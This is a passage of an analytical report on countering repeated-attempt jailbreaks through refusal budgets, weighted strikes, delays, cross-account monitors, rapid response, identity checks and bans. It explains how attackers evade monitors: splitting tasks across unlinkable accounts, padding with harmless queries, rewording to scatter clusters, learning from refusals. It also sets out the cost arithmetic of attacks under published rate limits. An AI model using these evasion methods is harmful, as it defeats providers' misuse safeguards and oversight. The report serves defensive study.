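The limit of ten makes the attacker give up about 200 times sooner, but lowers the chance of success only from 98% to 80%. Most successes come early, on requests with a high p. In practice the attacker pays for each account before using it, which moves the stopping point slightly, to 190 attempts on 19 accounts. Because many attacks succeed quickly, the average attacker spends only about $130, on six or seven accounts, for a roughly 80% chance of something worth $1,000.

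The limit works much better if the model is safer to begin with. Raising β to 4,000 lowers the average p to 0.01%. Without a limit, the attacker would then make about 36,000 attempts and have about a 60% chance of succeeding overall. With a limit of ten, the first attempt is worth ten cents on average and costs $2.01, so a rational attacker would not make it.

This calculation assumes the attacker's expectations are accurate. Someone who has read about other people's successes may start with too high an estimate of p and persist long after the attack has stopped being worthwhile. A success also raises the estimate. In the first example, the attacker estimates p at about 0.4% after 100 refusals. If the next attempt succeeds, the estimate for that request rises to 1.3%, which makes it more attractive to ask for further answers.

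### Strikes weighted by harm

A simple count of refusals treats a question about a password tool the same as one about a nerve agent. A provider could instead adapt DALock's charge for popular passwords, charging each request its chance of success multiplied by the harm that a compliant answer would do. If the provider locked the account once the total reached a threshold, the expected harm from that account would stay near or below the threshold, however many requests the user sent.

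Providers can estimate harm more easily than p. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that gives each text a graded risk score instead of a yes or no. Its scoring rules start from a base score for the level of risk, then add three points for each major risk factor and one for each minor factor. A provider could assign strikes in proportion to such a score.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that could help with choosing weights for strikes. Each of its five levels is several times as serious as the one before. The level depends on how far the technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack and how easily they can find it. A technique rates lower if an expert would have to sort through the answers it produces. The scale rates techniques instead of users' requests,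 but its exponential steps suit strikes too, because linear weights would make ten trivial refusals as serious as one grave one.

Anthropic also sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The company does not consider low-risk requests very concerning, even though Fable 5 blocks many of them. To use invented numbers, a provider might add 25 points to an account for each refused request in the prohibited category, five for high-risk work that defenders also do, and one for low-risk work, and lock the account at 50 points. The account would then lock after two prohibited requests or 50 low-risk ones.

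An attacker can exploit weights that do not match p. Suppose a plain request uses 25 points and succeeds 0.1% of the time, while a disguised version uses one point and succeeds 0.01% of the time. With 50 points, the attacker can make two plain attempts, for a 0.2% chance of success, or 50 disguised ones, for a 0.5% chance. To prevent this, the provider has to test disguised requests and base the weights on those with the highest chance of success per point.

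The score must also keep growing with the number of attempts. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) scores a conversation by taking the score of its most suspicious message and adding to it based on the share of suspicious messages and the variety of warning signs, up to a maximum of 1. Repeated asking has a weight of 0.2, the lowest of the five default categories. This score can flag a suspicious conversation, but it cannot serve as a budget because the share of suspicious messages does not increase when someone sends the same request a thousand times instead of ten.

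Strikes can measure how likely a user is to be an attacker instead of how much harm the requests might do. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* compares how probable a user's votes would be for an attacker and for an honest voter. For refusals, if attackers trigger a certain kind ten times as often as honest users do, each one multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by ten. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, a user with five such refusals is about as likely to be an attacker as not. The calculation treats the refusals as independent, so it would be unfair to a virologist whose ordinary work triggers them every day. An attacker can also imitate honest users, as the study found with voters who copied the public rankings.

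### Escalating delays and permanent lockouts

A provider can make each refusal more costly than the last instead of locking the account. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes such a system for AI agents that ask for extra permissions. The agent draws on a budget that refills at a steady rate, and every earlier request, including refused ones, makes the next one more expensive. The surcharge from each request halves after a fixed period T, so the price is multiplied by

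1 + λ × the sum of 2^(−age/T) over all earlier requests,

where λ sets the size of the surcharge. If λ is 1 and T is one day, ten requests in quick succession make the next one 11 times as expensive. After a day without requests the factor is six, and after a week the surcharge is only about 8%. This is gentle on an agent that repeats a request because of a temporary fault, but it does not stop a patient attacker. Someone who sends one request a day pays only double, however long the attack lasts.

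A delay that doubles with each refusal and never resets is much stricter. If the first refusal triggers a one-minute wait, an honest user with three refusals waits seven minutes in total. An attacker can make only 20 attempts in the first year and must wait until nearly the end of the second year to make the 21st. But if the provider caps the delay at an hour, the attacker can make almost 8,800 attempts in a year and, at p = 0.01%, has a 58% chance of success.

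These figures are for one account, and an attacker can avoid the delay by opening another. If waiting costs the attacker $1 an hour and an account costs $20, the cheapest plan is to abandon each account after nine attempts, which takes a little over four hours. The doubling delay then limits this attacker about as well as a lockout after nine refusals would, but honest users keep their accounts. Running many accounts at once lowers the cost of waiting, so an attacker who does this can get more attempts from each account.

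A lockout forces the attacker to pay for a new account or stop. But if the provider is wrong, a lockout does more damage than a delay, since an honest user may lose stored work along with access. It makes sense to combine the two, using delays for the first refusals and for low-weight categories, and a lockout once the weighted total is high enough that an innocent explanation is unlikely.

Another useful idea from the system for agents is to attach the budget to the owner's credentials, so that all of an owner's agents share it. Otherwise, an agent could get a fresh budget by creating a helper.

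### Attackers who will pay almost anything

Some attackers value one success so highly that no practical limit makes the attack unprofitable. If an answer is worth $1 million to someone, accounts cost $20 and the limit is ten, the attack is unprofitable only if p is below about two in a million. An attacker like this continues until the money runs out, so someone with a total of W to spend can make about W/(c + a/B) attempts.

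*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a lone novice with less than $30,000. At the invented prices, $30,000 buys three million attempts without a limit, about 14,900 with a limit of ten, and 1,500 with a limit of one. If p = 0.01%, the chance of success is almost 100% without a limit, 78% with a limit of ten, and 14% with a limit of one. Keeping the limit at ten and making p ten times smaller also lowers the chance to 14%, without locking honest users out after a single refusal.

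Refused requests are more useful for identifying such people than for deterring them. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, proposes requiring a passport from anyone who wants access to a model with advanced biology knowledge. Automatic monitors would pick out the most suspicious 0.1% of queries for human experts to read, and the provider would ban users who attempt misuse and report suspected bioterrorists to the authorities. If building a weapon takes 100 queries and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each one, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

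The chance of detection depends on how many queries the attacker needs. It is 79% with 30 queries and 5% with one. Greenblatt assumes that a novice would need hundreds, but acknowledges that a model might occasionally give answers so good that 30 or fewer would be dangerous. A reply to the post argues that this becomes more likely once models surpass human experts.

A low p helps here too, because even an attacker who wants only one answer must then send many queries. If the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of getting an answer before being caught is 16% at p = 1% and 0.2% at p = 0.01%. These figures assume that the monitors catch each query independently, but a wording that gets past them once will probably do so again. Greenblatt accepts that the plan fails against someone who can consistently evade both the model's refusals and the monitors.

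Even a 99.4% chance of detection may not be enough if many people try. Among 200 attackers, about one would finish undetected. Greenblatt therefore suggests that the provider shut down access or greatly improve its monitoring if more than three investigations are open at once.

### Safety cases that count bans and delay

A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical provider whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. When a user repeatedly makes suspicious requests, this provider temporarily suspends the account. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. Identity checks make it difficult to open another. The provider also retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

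The safety case measures an attack by the time it takes instead of the money it costs. Hired testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Real bans would keep interrupting them, so the provider instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team determines the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

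These tests give E(r), the total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests. Suppose that a novice with an unprotected model would make Q requests a day. Making r requests would take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The model assumes that the same answers are equally useful in both cases, so

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them.

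The provider calculates the expected annual harm by averaging the chance of success over the amounts of time novices are willing to spend, then multiplying that average by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. It then subtracts the harm it would expect if the model did not exist to get the risk that the model adds.

Suppose a project needs 300 answers and the user gets three a day, so it takes 100 days. If the provider bans the user after every ten answers and each ban delays the project by two days, the 30 bans add 60 days. Novices who would keep trying for more than 100 days but less than 160 now fail. These numbers are invented, because Clymer and colleagues give no figure for how long one ban delays a user. A provider would need that figure to choose a limit by this method.

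Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical provider commits to correcting a dangerous weakness within a month. In an example simulation, the risk exceeds the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices need time to use the answers. They describe the one-month period as arbitrary and the model's parameters as highly uncertain, so the three-month figure is an illustration of the method, not a forecast.

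The model also assumes that safeguards affect risk only by making misuse take longer. A novice who can buy ready-made accounts can spend money to save time, so bans would delay the novice much less than they delayed the testers, unless the testers were also allowed to buy accounts. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or when the harm occurs faster than the provider can respond.

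The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. A provider would therefore have to measure E(r) again for each new model.

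## Attackers who use many accounts: proofs and simulations

A limit on refusals per account works as calculated only if each attacker has one account. An attacker with m accounts that the provider cannot link gets mB attempts instead of B, and the chance of at least one success rises to

1 − (1 − p)^(mB).

A provider can respond by linking accounts or by counting attempts at each harmful goal across all accounts. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that counting by goal can help when every attempt is recognizably harmful. Its effectiveness is provably limited when the attacker can split the goal into requests that honest users also make.

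### How budgets multiply

To keep the risk from one attacker with m accounts at or below e, the provider can allow only about e/(mp) refusals per account. At p = 0.01% and a tolerated risk of 1%, the limit is 100 refusals per account if the attacker has one account, ten if they have ten, and one if they have a hundred. If the attacker has more than a hundred accounts, the risk exceeds 1% even when the provider locks each account after its first refusal.

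Linking accounts reduces m. Suppose an attacker's 100 accounts use only five payment cards, and the provider gives each card a budget of 100 refusals. The attacker then gets 500 attempts instead of 10,000, and at the same p the chance of success falls from 63% to 5%. But employees whose company pays for all their accounts with one card would also share a budget, and a few security engineers could use it up for everyone.

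The provider can also try to recognize the new accounts that an attacker opens after a lockout. If it closes 90% of them before the attacker can use them, the attacker has to open ten times as many, at ten times the cost, but the number of attempts still has no limit.

### One budget for each harmful goal

If each harmful goal has a budget of B attempts, an attacker gets only B attempts at that goal however many accounts they open. The system has to recognize reworded requests for the same goal, keep one count across all the provider's servers, and check that count before sending each answer.

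When the count reaches B, the provider can block the goal instead of locking out users. It then refuses every later request that matches the goal, without running the model. If the model already refuses nearly all such requests, honest users lose very little, even if curious users or safety testers exhaust the budget. The block harms people whose legitimate questions resemble the goal, because it refuses all of those questions and the model might have answered most of them.

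The protection then depends on how well the software matches requests that share a goal. If it treats rewordings of one goal as w separate goals, the attacker gets wB attempts, and new wordings are easier to produce than new accounts. Looser matching lowers w but catches more harmless questions. Small random changes to a request, like those in the best-of-N experiment, should be among the easier variations to match. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of refused requests, and treats high similarity among them as a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts.

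### Attackers who split the task

Counting refusals misses requests that the model does not refuse, such as those in a decomposition attack, where someone splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless, asks for each part separately and combines the answers. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps an attacker. They wrote 50 biology questions that models with strong safety training usually refused and that weak models got wrong. A weak model then split each question, sent the parts to a stronger model and assembled the answers.

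GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions correctly when asked directly and at most 19% under four kinds of jailbreak, but 45% to 51% under decomposition. The questions were multiple-choice, so part of that score is luck. On several models with weaker safeguards, ordinary jailbreaks worked at least as well as decomposition. GPT-5 complied with only about 48% of the parts into which the questions were split, so a strike count would still have registered this attack, though more slowly than it would have registered a series of direct requests.

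A standard filter that judged each part alone had an AUC of 0.60, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. The researchers therefore judged users instead of requests. A monitor that read each user's latest queries worked until the attacker added many harmless ones, which pushed the suspicious ones out of its window. A second monitor kept the 30 most suspicious queries from each user's history of up to 400 queries in the tests. With a large Llama model as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Mixing in harmless queries still caused many more false alarms.

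A strike count has the same advantage as this second monitor, since harmless queries do not erase old strikes. Both are weak against an attacker who spreads 30 suspicious queries over 30 accounts, because each account's history then contains only one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor needs a stable account, but argue that opening new accounts costs the attacker money and may create other suspicious patterns.

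### When the provider cannot link the accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) examined how well any monitor could do if an attacker sends the parts of a task from accounts that nobody can connect. For example, three accounts might each ask for one part of a harmful program. They may belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so a monitor that works from them makes the same decisions. Using a better classifier or reading the model's answers does not help, because both only process the same requests further.

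The provider can then stop the attack only by refusing some part to everyone who asks for it. To measure how this would affect harmless requests, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused outright. The tasks had 365 parts in total, and a model would supply each part when asked for it alone. They also generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. They then calculated the best result that an ideal defender could achieve with the full history, correct information about which accounts the provider can link, and exact knowledge of what each request would supply.

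If the attacker tries each part once, this defender has to block one part of every task to stop all the attacks. Even if it chooses the parts that honest users want least, it refuses 17.5% of harmless requests. If it stops only a quarter of the tasks, it refuses 2.2% of harmless requests.

The defender can refuse far fewer harmless requests if honest users are recognizable. Suppose the harmless requests for each part always come from one established group of accounts, while the attacker uses a new group. The defender can then serve the established group and refuse the new one. In the test data, this stopped every attack and refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests. But if honest users also arrive on new accounts that look just like the attacker's, the share of harmless requests refused returns to 17.5%. With randomly generated groupings, a defender that could refuse 1% of the harmless requests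 still let a median of 80% of the attacks through.

Retries remove the advantage even in the favorable case. With a cap of 1% on refused harmless requests, attack success rises from zero with one attempt at each part to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. Sun and colleagues prove that, for any fixed low cap, attack success approaches 100% as retries increase. To stop someone who tries sixteen times, the defender has to refuse all sixteen attempts, and do the same to every honest user it cannot tell apart from the attacker. Each blocked honest user then uses up sixteen of the refusals the cap allows instead of one.

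How serious this is depends on how the provider counts the harm to honest users. With sixteen attempts, refusing 1% of harmless requests leaves only about one honest user's task in 1,600 permanently unanswered. Sun and colleagues show that if the cap limited unanswered tasks instead of refused requests, the number of retries would not affect the ideal defender's best result. A provider could therefore reasonably refuse more than 1% of harmless requests, if it accepts that a few people will ask repeatedly and never get an answer.

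An attacker can also learn from refusals. In a separate simulation with 3,072 combinations of settings, an attacker who always presented requests in the same way had a median success rate of 47.2%. Another attacker reached 99.4% by using Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that favors the options most likely to be best while still trying others. This attacker needed to know only whether each request got through. The provider learns much less from a refusal, because it cannot tell whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

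Real monitors fell well short of the ideal defender. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including one that did nothing, and capped refusals at 1% of requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best realistic monitor that stayed within both caps still let 97.6% of the attacks through on the first attempt. Another monitor was given exact information about which part each request supplied. With one record for all accounts, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the harmless requests. With a separate record for each group of linked accounts, it refused no harmless requests but stopped no attacks.

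*TwinGate* (2026), an earlier monitor by Sun and others, was designed for traffic that nobody can trace to accounts. It had cut the success rate of simulated adaptive attacks to 18%, but in the new test it stopped no attacks within the caps. Monitors did better when few honest users requested the same parts. With one harmless request for each attack request, one monitor held the attack success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task to 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% by the fifth.

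The proof shows what a monitor cannot do if accounts cannot be linked to each other, but not how often that is the case. The tasks were synthetic, and models wrote the harmless requests. No public data show how real attackers and honest users are spread across accounts.

### What carries over to resampling

The arithmetic of retries carries over directly. If part i gets through with probability r_i on each attempt, and the attacker makes R independent attempts at each part, the chance of getting them all is the product, over all the parts, of

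1 − (1 − r_i)^R.

For a task with one part, this is the ordinary formula for repeated attempts, with r in place of p. Attackers also evade a per-account strike count by opening new accounts, just as they evaded the monitor that kept separate records.

The main obstacle in the proof is that each part of the attack is harmless alone, so the provider cannot tell an attacker's request from an honest one. Most resampling attacks do not present this obstacle, because every attempt contains the whole harmful request. The provider does not need to know which accounts belong together, since one answer completes the attack whichever account receives it. It can count and block the request by its content, with little effect on honest users.

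Requests with both harmful and legitimate uses are an intermediate case, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words. If nothing else distinguishes them, the provider has to refuse the engineer as often as the criminal. A budget for each goal therefore suits requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make. For other requests, the provider needs evidence about the person asking. Sun and colleagues list payment, reputation, anonymous credentials and reliable links between accounts as possible sources, all of which reduce users' access or privacy to some degree.

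### Clustering requests across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups requests by content across accounts. Several of the researchers also worked on the 2025 benchmark.

An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each new request is, given the rest of its conversation. The system then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the cluster of similar conversations, drawn from all users, whose center is nearest. If no center is close enough, the conversation starts a new cluster. Each cluster stores its most suspicious entries. A second language model reviews the new request if it looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if several moderately suspicious entries from different sessions have built up in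 its cluster. This model reads the request with the most suspicious earlier entries and allows or refuses it.

Comparing a conversation with the cluster centers is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and few requests go to the second model. The extra delay is therefore negligible for about 99% of the traffic.

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which one model divides a hacking exercise among agents on separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks. The team then mixed the attack conversations into ordinary coding and web traffic.

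| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Clustering | 66% | 1.5% |

The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the slowest detections took about 25 harmful steps instead of 37. At that setting the monitor caught 85% of the attacks and refused 4.3% of the harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor would have had to refuse 9% to catch as many.

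Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table does not show this clearly because its figures come from different false-alarm rates, but it does show that both monitors miss more attacks as harmless traffic grows. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a million harmless conversations would produce about 15,000 wrong refusals.

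The most useful result for resampling came from a test of the monitor's weaknesses, in which six people attacked successive versions of it for two months with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as distributed attacks, because the attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak even after switching user names. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then leveled off.

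The same test showed that changes in vocabulary could spread one attack over several neighboring clusters and delay its detection. Rewording thus multiplied the attacker's budget, and the researchers reduced this effect by letting the monitor draw on several related clusters instead of one. They also found that ambiguous entries stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms.

The monitor would still need a change to handle plain resampling. It removes exact duplicates from each cluster, which is sensible when the aim is to collect different pieces of an attack, but it would reduce a thousand identical copies of one harmful request to a single entry. The provider would have to count the copies before discarding them, which is technically simple.

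Sun and colleagues tested an adaptation of this monitor and found that it stopped no attacks within their caps on refusals of harmless requests. This is compatible with the better results above because the published settings refused 1.5% or more of the harmless conversations, whereas Sun and colleagues allowed 1% of closely matched requests and 0.5% of the rest. Brown and colleagues also used everyday coding and web tasks as harmless traffic, which are easier to separate from an attack than harmless requests for exactly the same parts. Openly harmful requests should be easier still to separate from ordinary traffic, so Brown and colleagues' test is the better guide to resampling, though neither study measured resampling.

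### What delay is worth

A provider that cannot stop an attacker with many accounts may still slow them down long enough to find and fix the weakness they are exploiting. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance d of starting an investigation, whichever account it comes from. The chance that the attacker succeeds before an investigation starts is then about p/(p + d), regardless of the number of accounts or the speed of the attack.

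Speed matters between detection and repair because the provider can close only the accounts it knows about. The table shows the attacker's chance of success in this period if p is 0.01% and each remaining account can make 100 attempts a day.

| Remaining accounts | Repair within an hour | Within a day | Within 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 1% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 10% | 83% |
| 100 | 4% | 63% | nearly 100% |

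If an attacker has ten times as many accounts, the provider has a tenth of the time before the risk reaches the same level. Lowering the rate limit tenfold would compensate, but it would slow every honest user too.

Detection may also come too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished split-up attacks from harmless tasks well, with an AUC of 0.95. But all 17 were poor at raising the first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. The provider can still use a late alarm to repair the weakness, but by then the attacker already has the answer.

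### Rapid response

The idea of relying on quick repairs goes back to *Rapid Response* by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024). They argued that since nobody had built a model that resists every jailbreak, providers should learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They tested this on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a filter on incoming requests.

The researchers took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and had another model write up to 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful goals. They then retrained the filter on the imitations together with ordinary requests. This cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by 99.6% on average, and of new variants by 93.6%, with only a small increase in refused harmless requests. The average success rate across both groups was about 1.3% after retraining with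 the imitations, compared with 12% after retraining without them.

If a repair lowered p for a request by 93.6%, an attacker would need about 16 times as many attempts for the same chance of success, and a provider could keep its old budget at much lower risk. However, none of the six jailbreaks relied on plain repetition. The random changes in best-of-N jailbreaking follow no pattern of meaning that a filter could learn, so it may be simpler to train the filter on the harmful goal itself.

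Peng and colleagues say that quick repairs are enough only if the provider notices a new jailbreak soon after it appears and updates the system quickly, and if no single failure can do great harm. Their experiments also assume that the provider can identify a harmful answer after sending it, so at least one attacker has received one by then. Quick repairs therefore suit misuse that takes hundreds of answers, such as a long hacking campaign, but not misuse that needs only one good answer.

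Later work has tried to make the updates continuous. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that an existing filter's detection rate fell to between 12% and 50% against three kinds of jailbreak, and proposed a filter that keeps learning from new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one that has been updated six times in a working product. Software monitors live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and new kinds of harmful content. AI agents then write pairs of harmful and harmless examples, weight the training toward cases the current filter gets wrong, retrain it and choose the next step. The filter has only 1.7 billion parameters, so frequent retraining takes little compute.

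The repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was ready 18 days after the government's restrictions, which gives an idea of how long the process takes at a large company. The delay probably did little harm here. According to Anthropic, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could demonstrate the same exploit. But a real attacker would have kept the technique secret instead of reporting it, and the time needed to detect it would have added to the 18 days.

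## Limits and enforcement at AI providers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish rate limits for paying developers, but these limits allow far more attempts than any budget calculated from p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. None of their rate-limit pages lists a cap on refused requests. Anthropic relies mainly on filters, investigations and bans to counter misuse, and its reports describe banned users who came back within days.

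### What the published limits allow

The table gives the standard limits for developers. Anthropic's figures are for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's come from *GPT-6 Astra*, its developer page for that model. Google shows its request limits for each model only to logged-in customers, so the table gives its spending limits as of July 2026.

| Provider | Limit applies to | Lowest standard paid tier | Highest published tier |
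|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Organization | 4,000 requests a minute, $500 a month | 13,000 requests a minute, $200,000 a month |
| OpenAI | Organization and project | 5,000 requests a minute | 15,000 requests a minute |
| Google | Project | $10 per ten minutes, billing cap of $250 | $200 per ten minutes, billing cap of $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

An attacker on OpenAI's lowest paid tier could make millions of attempts a day. If each attempt uses 200 tokens for the request and 100 for a short refusal, the tier's limit of a million tokens a minute allows about 3,300 attempts a minute, or 4.8 million a day. The attacker would reach this limit before the limit on requests. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, each attempt costs 0.7 cents, and a full day costs about $34,000. Few attackers would need a full day. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success,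 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, cost $70 and take three minutes. If the model reasons for another 1,000 tokens before it refuses, each attempt costs about six cents and the daily maximum falls to about 1.1 million attempts.

At the same p, a provider that tolerates a 1% risk can allow only 100 attempts. The account in the example could make these in two seconds for 70 cents. Spending caps are also far too loose. If an attempt cost 0.7 cents at every provider, Google's $250 cap would pay for about 36,000 attempts and Anthropic's $500 cap for about 71,000. Google's ten-minute limit would allow about 1,400 attempts, enough for a 13% chance of success in each window. OpenAI also sets a monthly usage limit for each organization, which might stop an attacker sooner.

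The limits are this high because they exist mainly to share out capacity. A developer's account may carry requests from thousands of people, so a strike count for the whole account could cut off all of them because of one person. OpenAI advises developers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. Such a limit resembles a query budget with a lockout, but it counts all use instead of refusals, and the developer has to enforce it.

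Anthropic holds some new customers below the standard tiers until they build a history, partly to prevent fraud. Google requires $100 in payments and a three-day wait for its second paid tier, and $1,000 and 30 days for its third. These rules make an account with high limits expensive to replace. However, an attacker with many accounts needs only a few hundred attempts from each, so they can stay on the lowest tier.

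Batch processing would complicate a limit on refusals. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in a batch, so a provider that counted refusals only after a batch finished could let an attacker make that many attempts before locking the account.

The companies may well count refusals internally. If they published a threshold, attackers would know how many refusals they could safely collect, so the lack of one on the rate-limit pages is weak evidence about what the companies do in practice.

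### Investigations and bans

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the work of the team that handles serious misuse. The team looks for suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies who is behind it if the evidence allows, bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve the safeguards.

A single refusal can start this process. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a case from May in which a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous, and the application named a military institute as the place of work. The classifier appeared to have blocked every related exchange, and a limit of 100 refusals would have recorded one strike without acting. Investigators still followed the request up and traced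 it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it.

Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. This gives a rough estimate of how long a ban delays a determined operator. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues needs such an estimate but doesn't include one. The estimate is based on one operator who already had resellers and false accounts, so a lone novice would probably need longer.

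Published ban figures cover particular kinds of misuse rather than all bans. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), summarizes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts for copying its models, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. Neither number is a count of the people behind the accounts.

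Providers ban some users for violations that are easier to prove than harmful intent. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and described most of the work as medical. The classifier let nearly all of it through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons of mass harm. Anthropic banned these researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. A rule that bans users after a set number of refusals would have missed them, since they received few.

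### Identity checks and trusted access

Anthropic can also require an account's owner to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers from verification, but it lets an attacker use each new account until it looks suspicious. To enforce a strict refusal budget from the first attempt, a provider would have to verify people before giving them access.

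Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually rely on the identity checks that banks must run on their customers. A payment from a verified bank account would then help show who was behind an AI account. But the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's reports often used stolen cards, which would point to the wrong person.

Trusted-access programs go further and limit sensitive capabilities to approved people or institutions. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that classifiers alone cannot separate beneficial from harmful expert-level work. It now considers such programs the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. They also suit computer security, where the same problem arises.

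Such a program would make a refusal budget much easier to enforce, because an attacker who can open a second email address in minutes can't easily set up a second laboratory to get another usable account. The provider can also relax its filters for approved users, so they collect fewer undeserved strikes. The main weakness is that some of the people Anthropic worries about have real credentials. One of the researchers in its report was working on bird flu in what the company considered a credible institutional setting, and still hid behind a privacy email service and a US server.

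Privacy agreements can hinder enforcement. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their requests and answers. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content, and its users continued to reach Claude that way after the bans. OpenAI offers the same arrangement to eligible customers, subject to approval. A provider could count refusals without storing any text, but it would have little to investigate if the count became suspiciously high.

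### Networks of fraudulent accounts

The largest account networks that Anthropic has described were built for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid others from copying Claude this way, and it doesn't offer Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report attributed further campaigns to seven companies. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

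| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | up to 860 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | about 771,000 | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |

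The last column shows why limits on individual accounts do little against such networks. On average, these accounts stayed far below a limit of thousands of requests a minute. Moonshot's average account sent so few requests in those ten days that even a budget of 100 queries of any kind, which honest users would find intolerable, would not have stopped it.

Bans did not end the largest campaign either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In all, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them so it can act against the whole network at once.

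A network of this size could also defeat a strict refusal budget. With 5,000 accounts that the provider could not link, and p = 0.01%, an attacker would have a 39% chance of success even if each account locked after its first refusal. With ten refusals per account, the chance would exceed 99%. These campaigns are evidence that companies with far more money than a lone attacker can assemble that many accounts. They are not evidence of resampling, because most of the exchanges concerned tasks such as coding, which Claude does not refuse.

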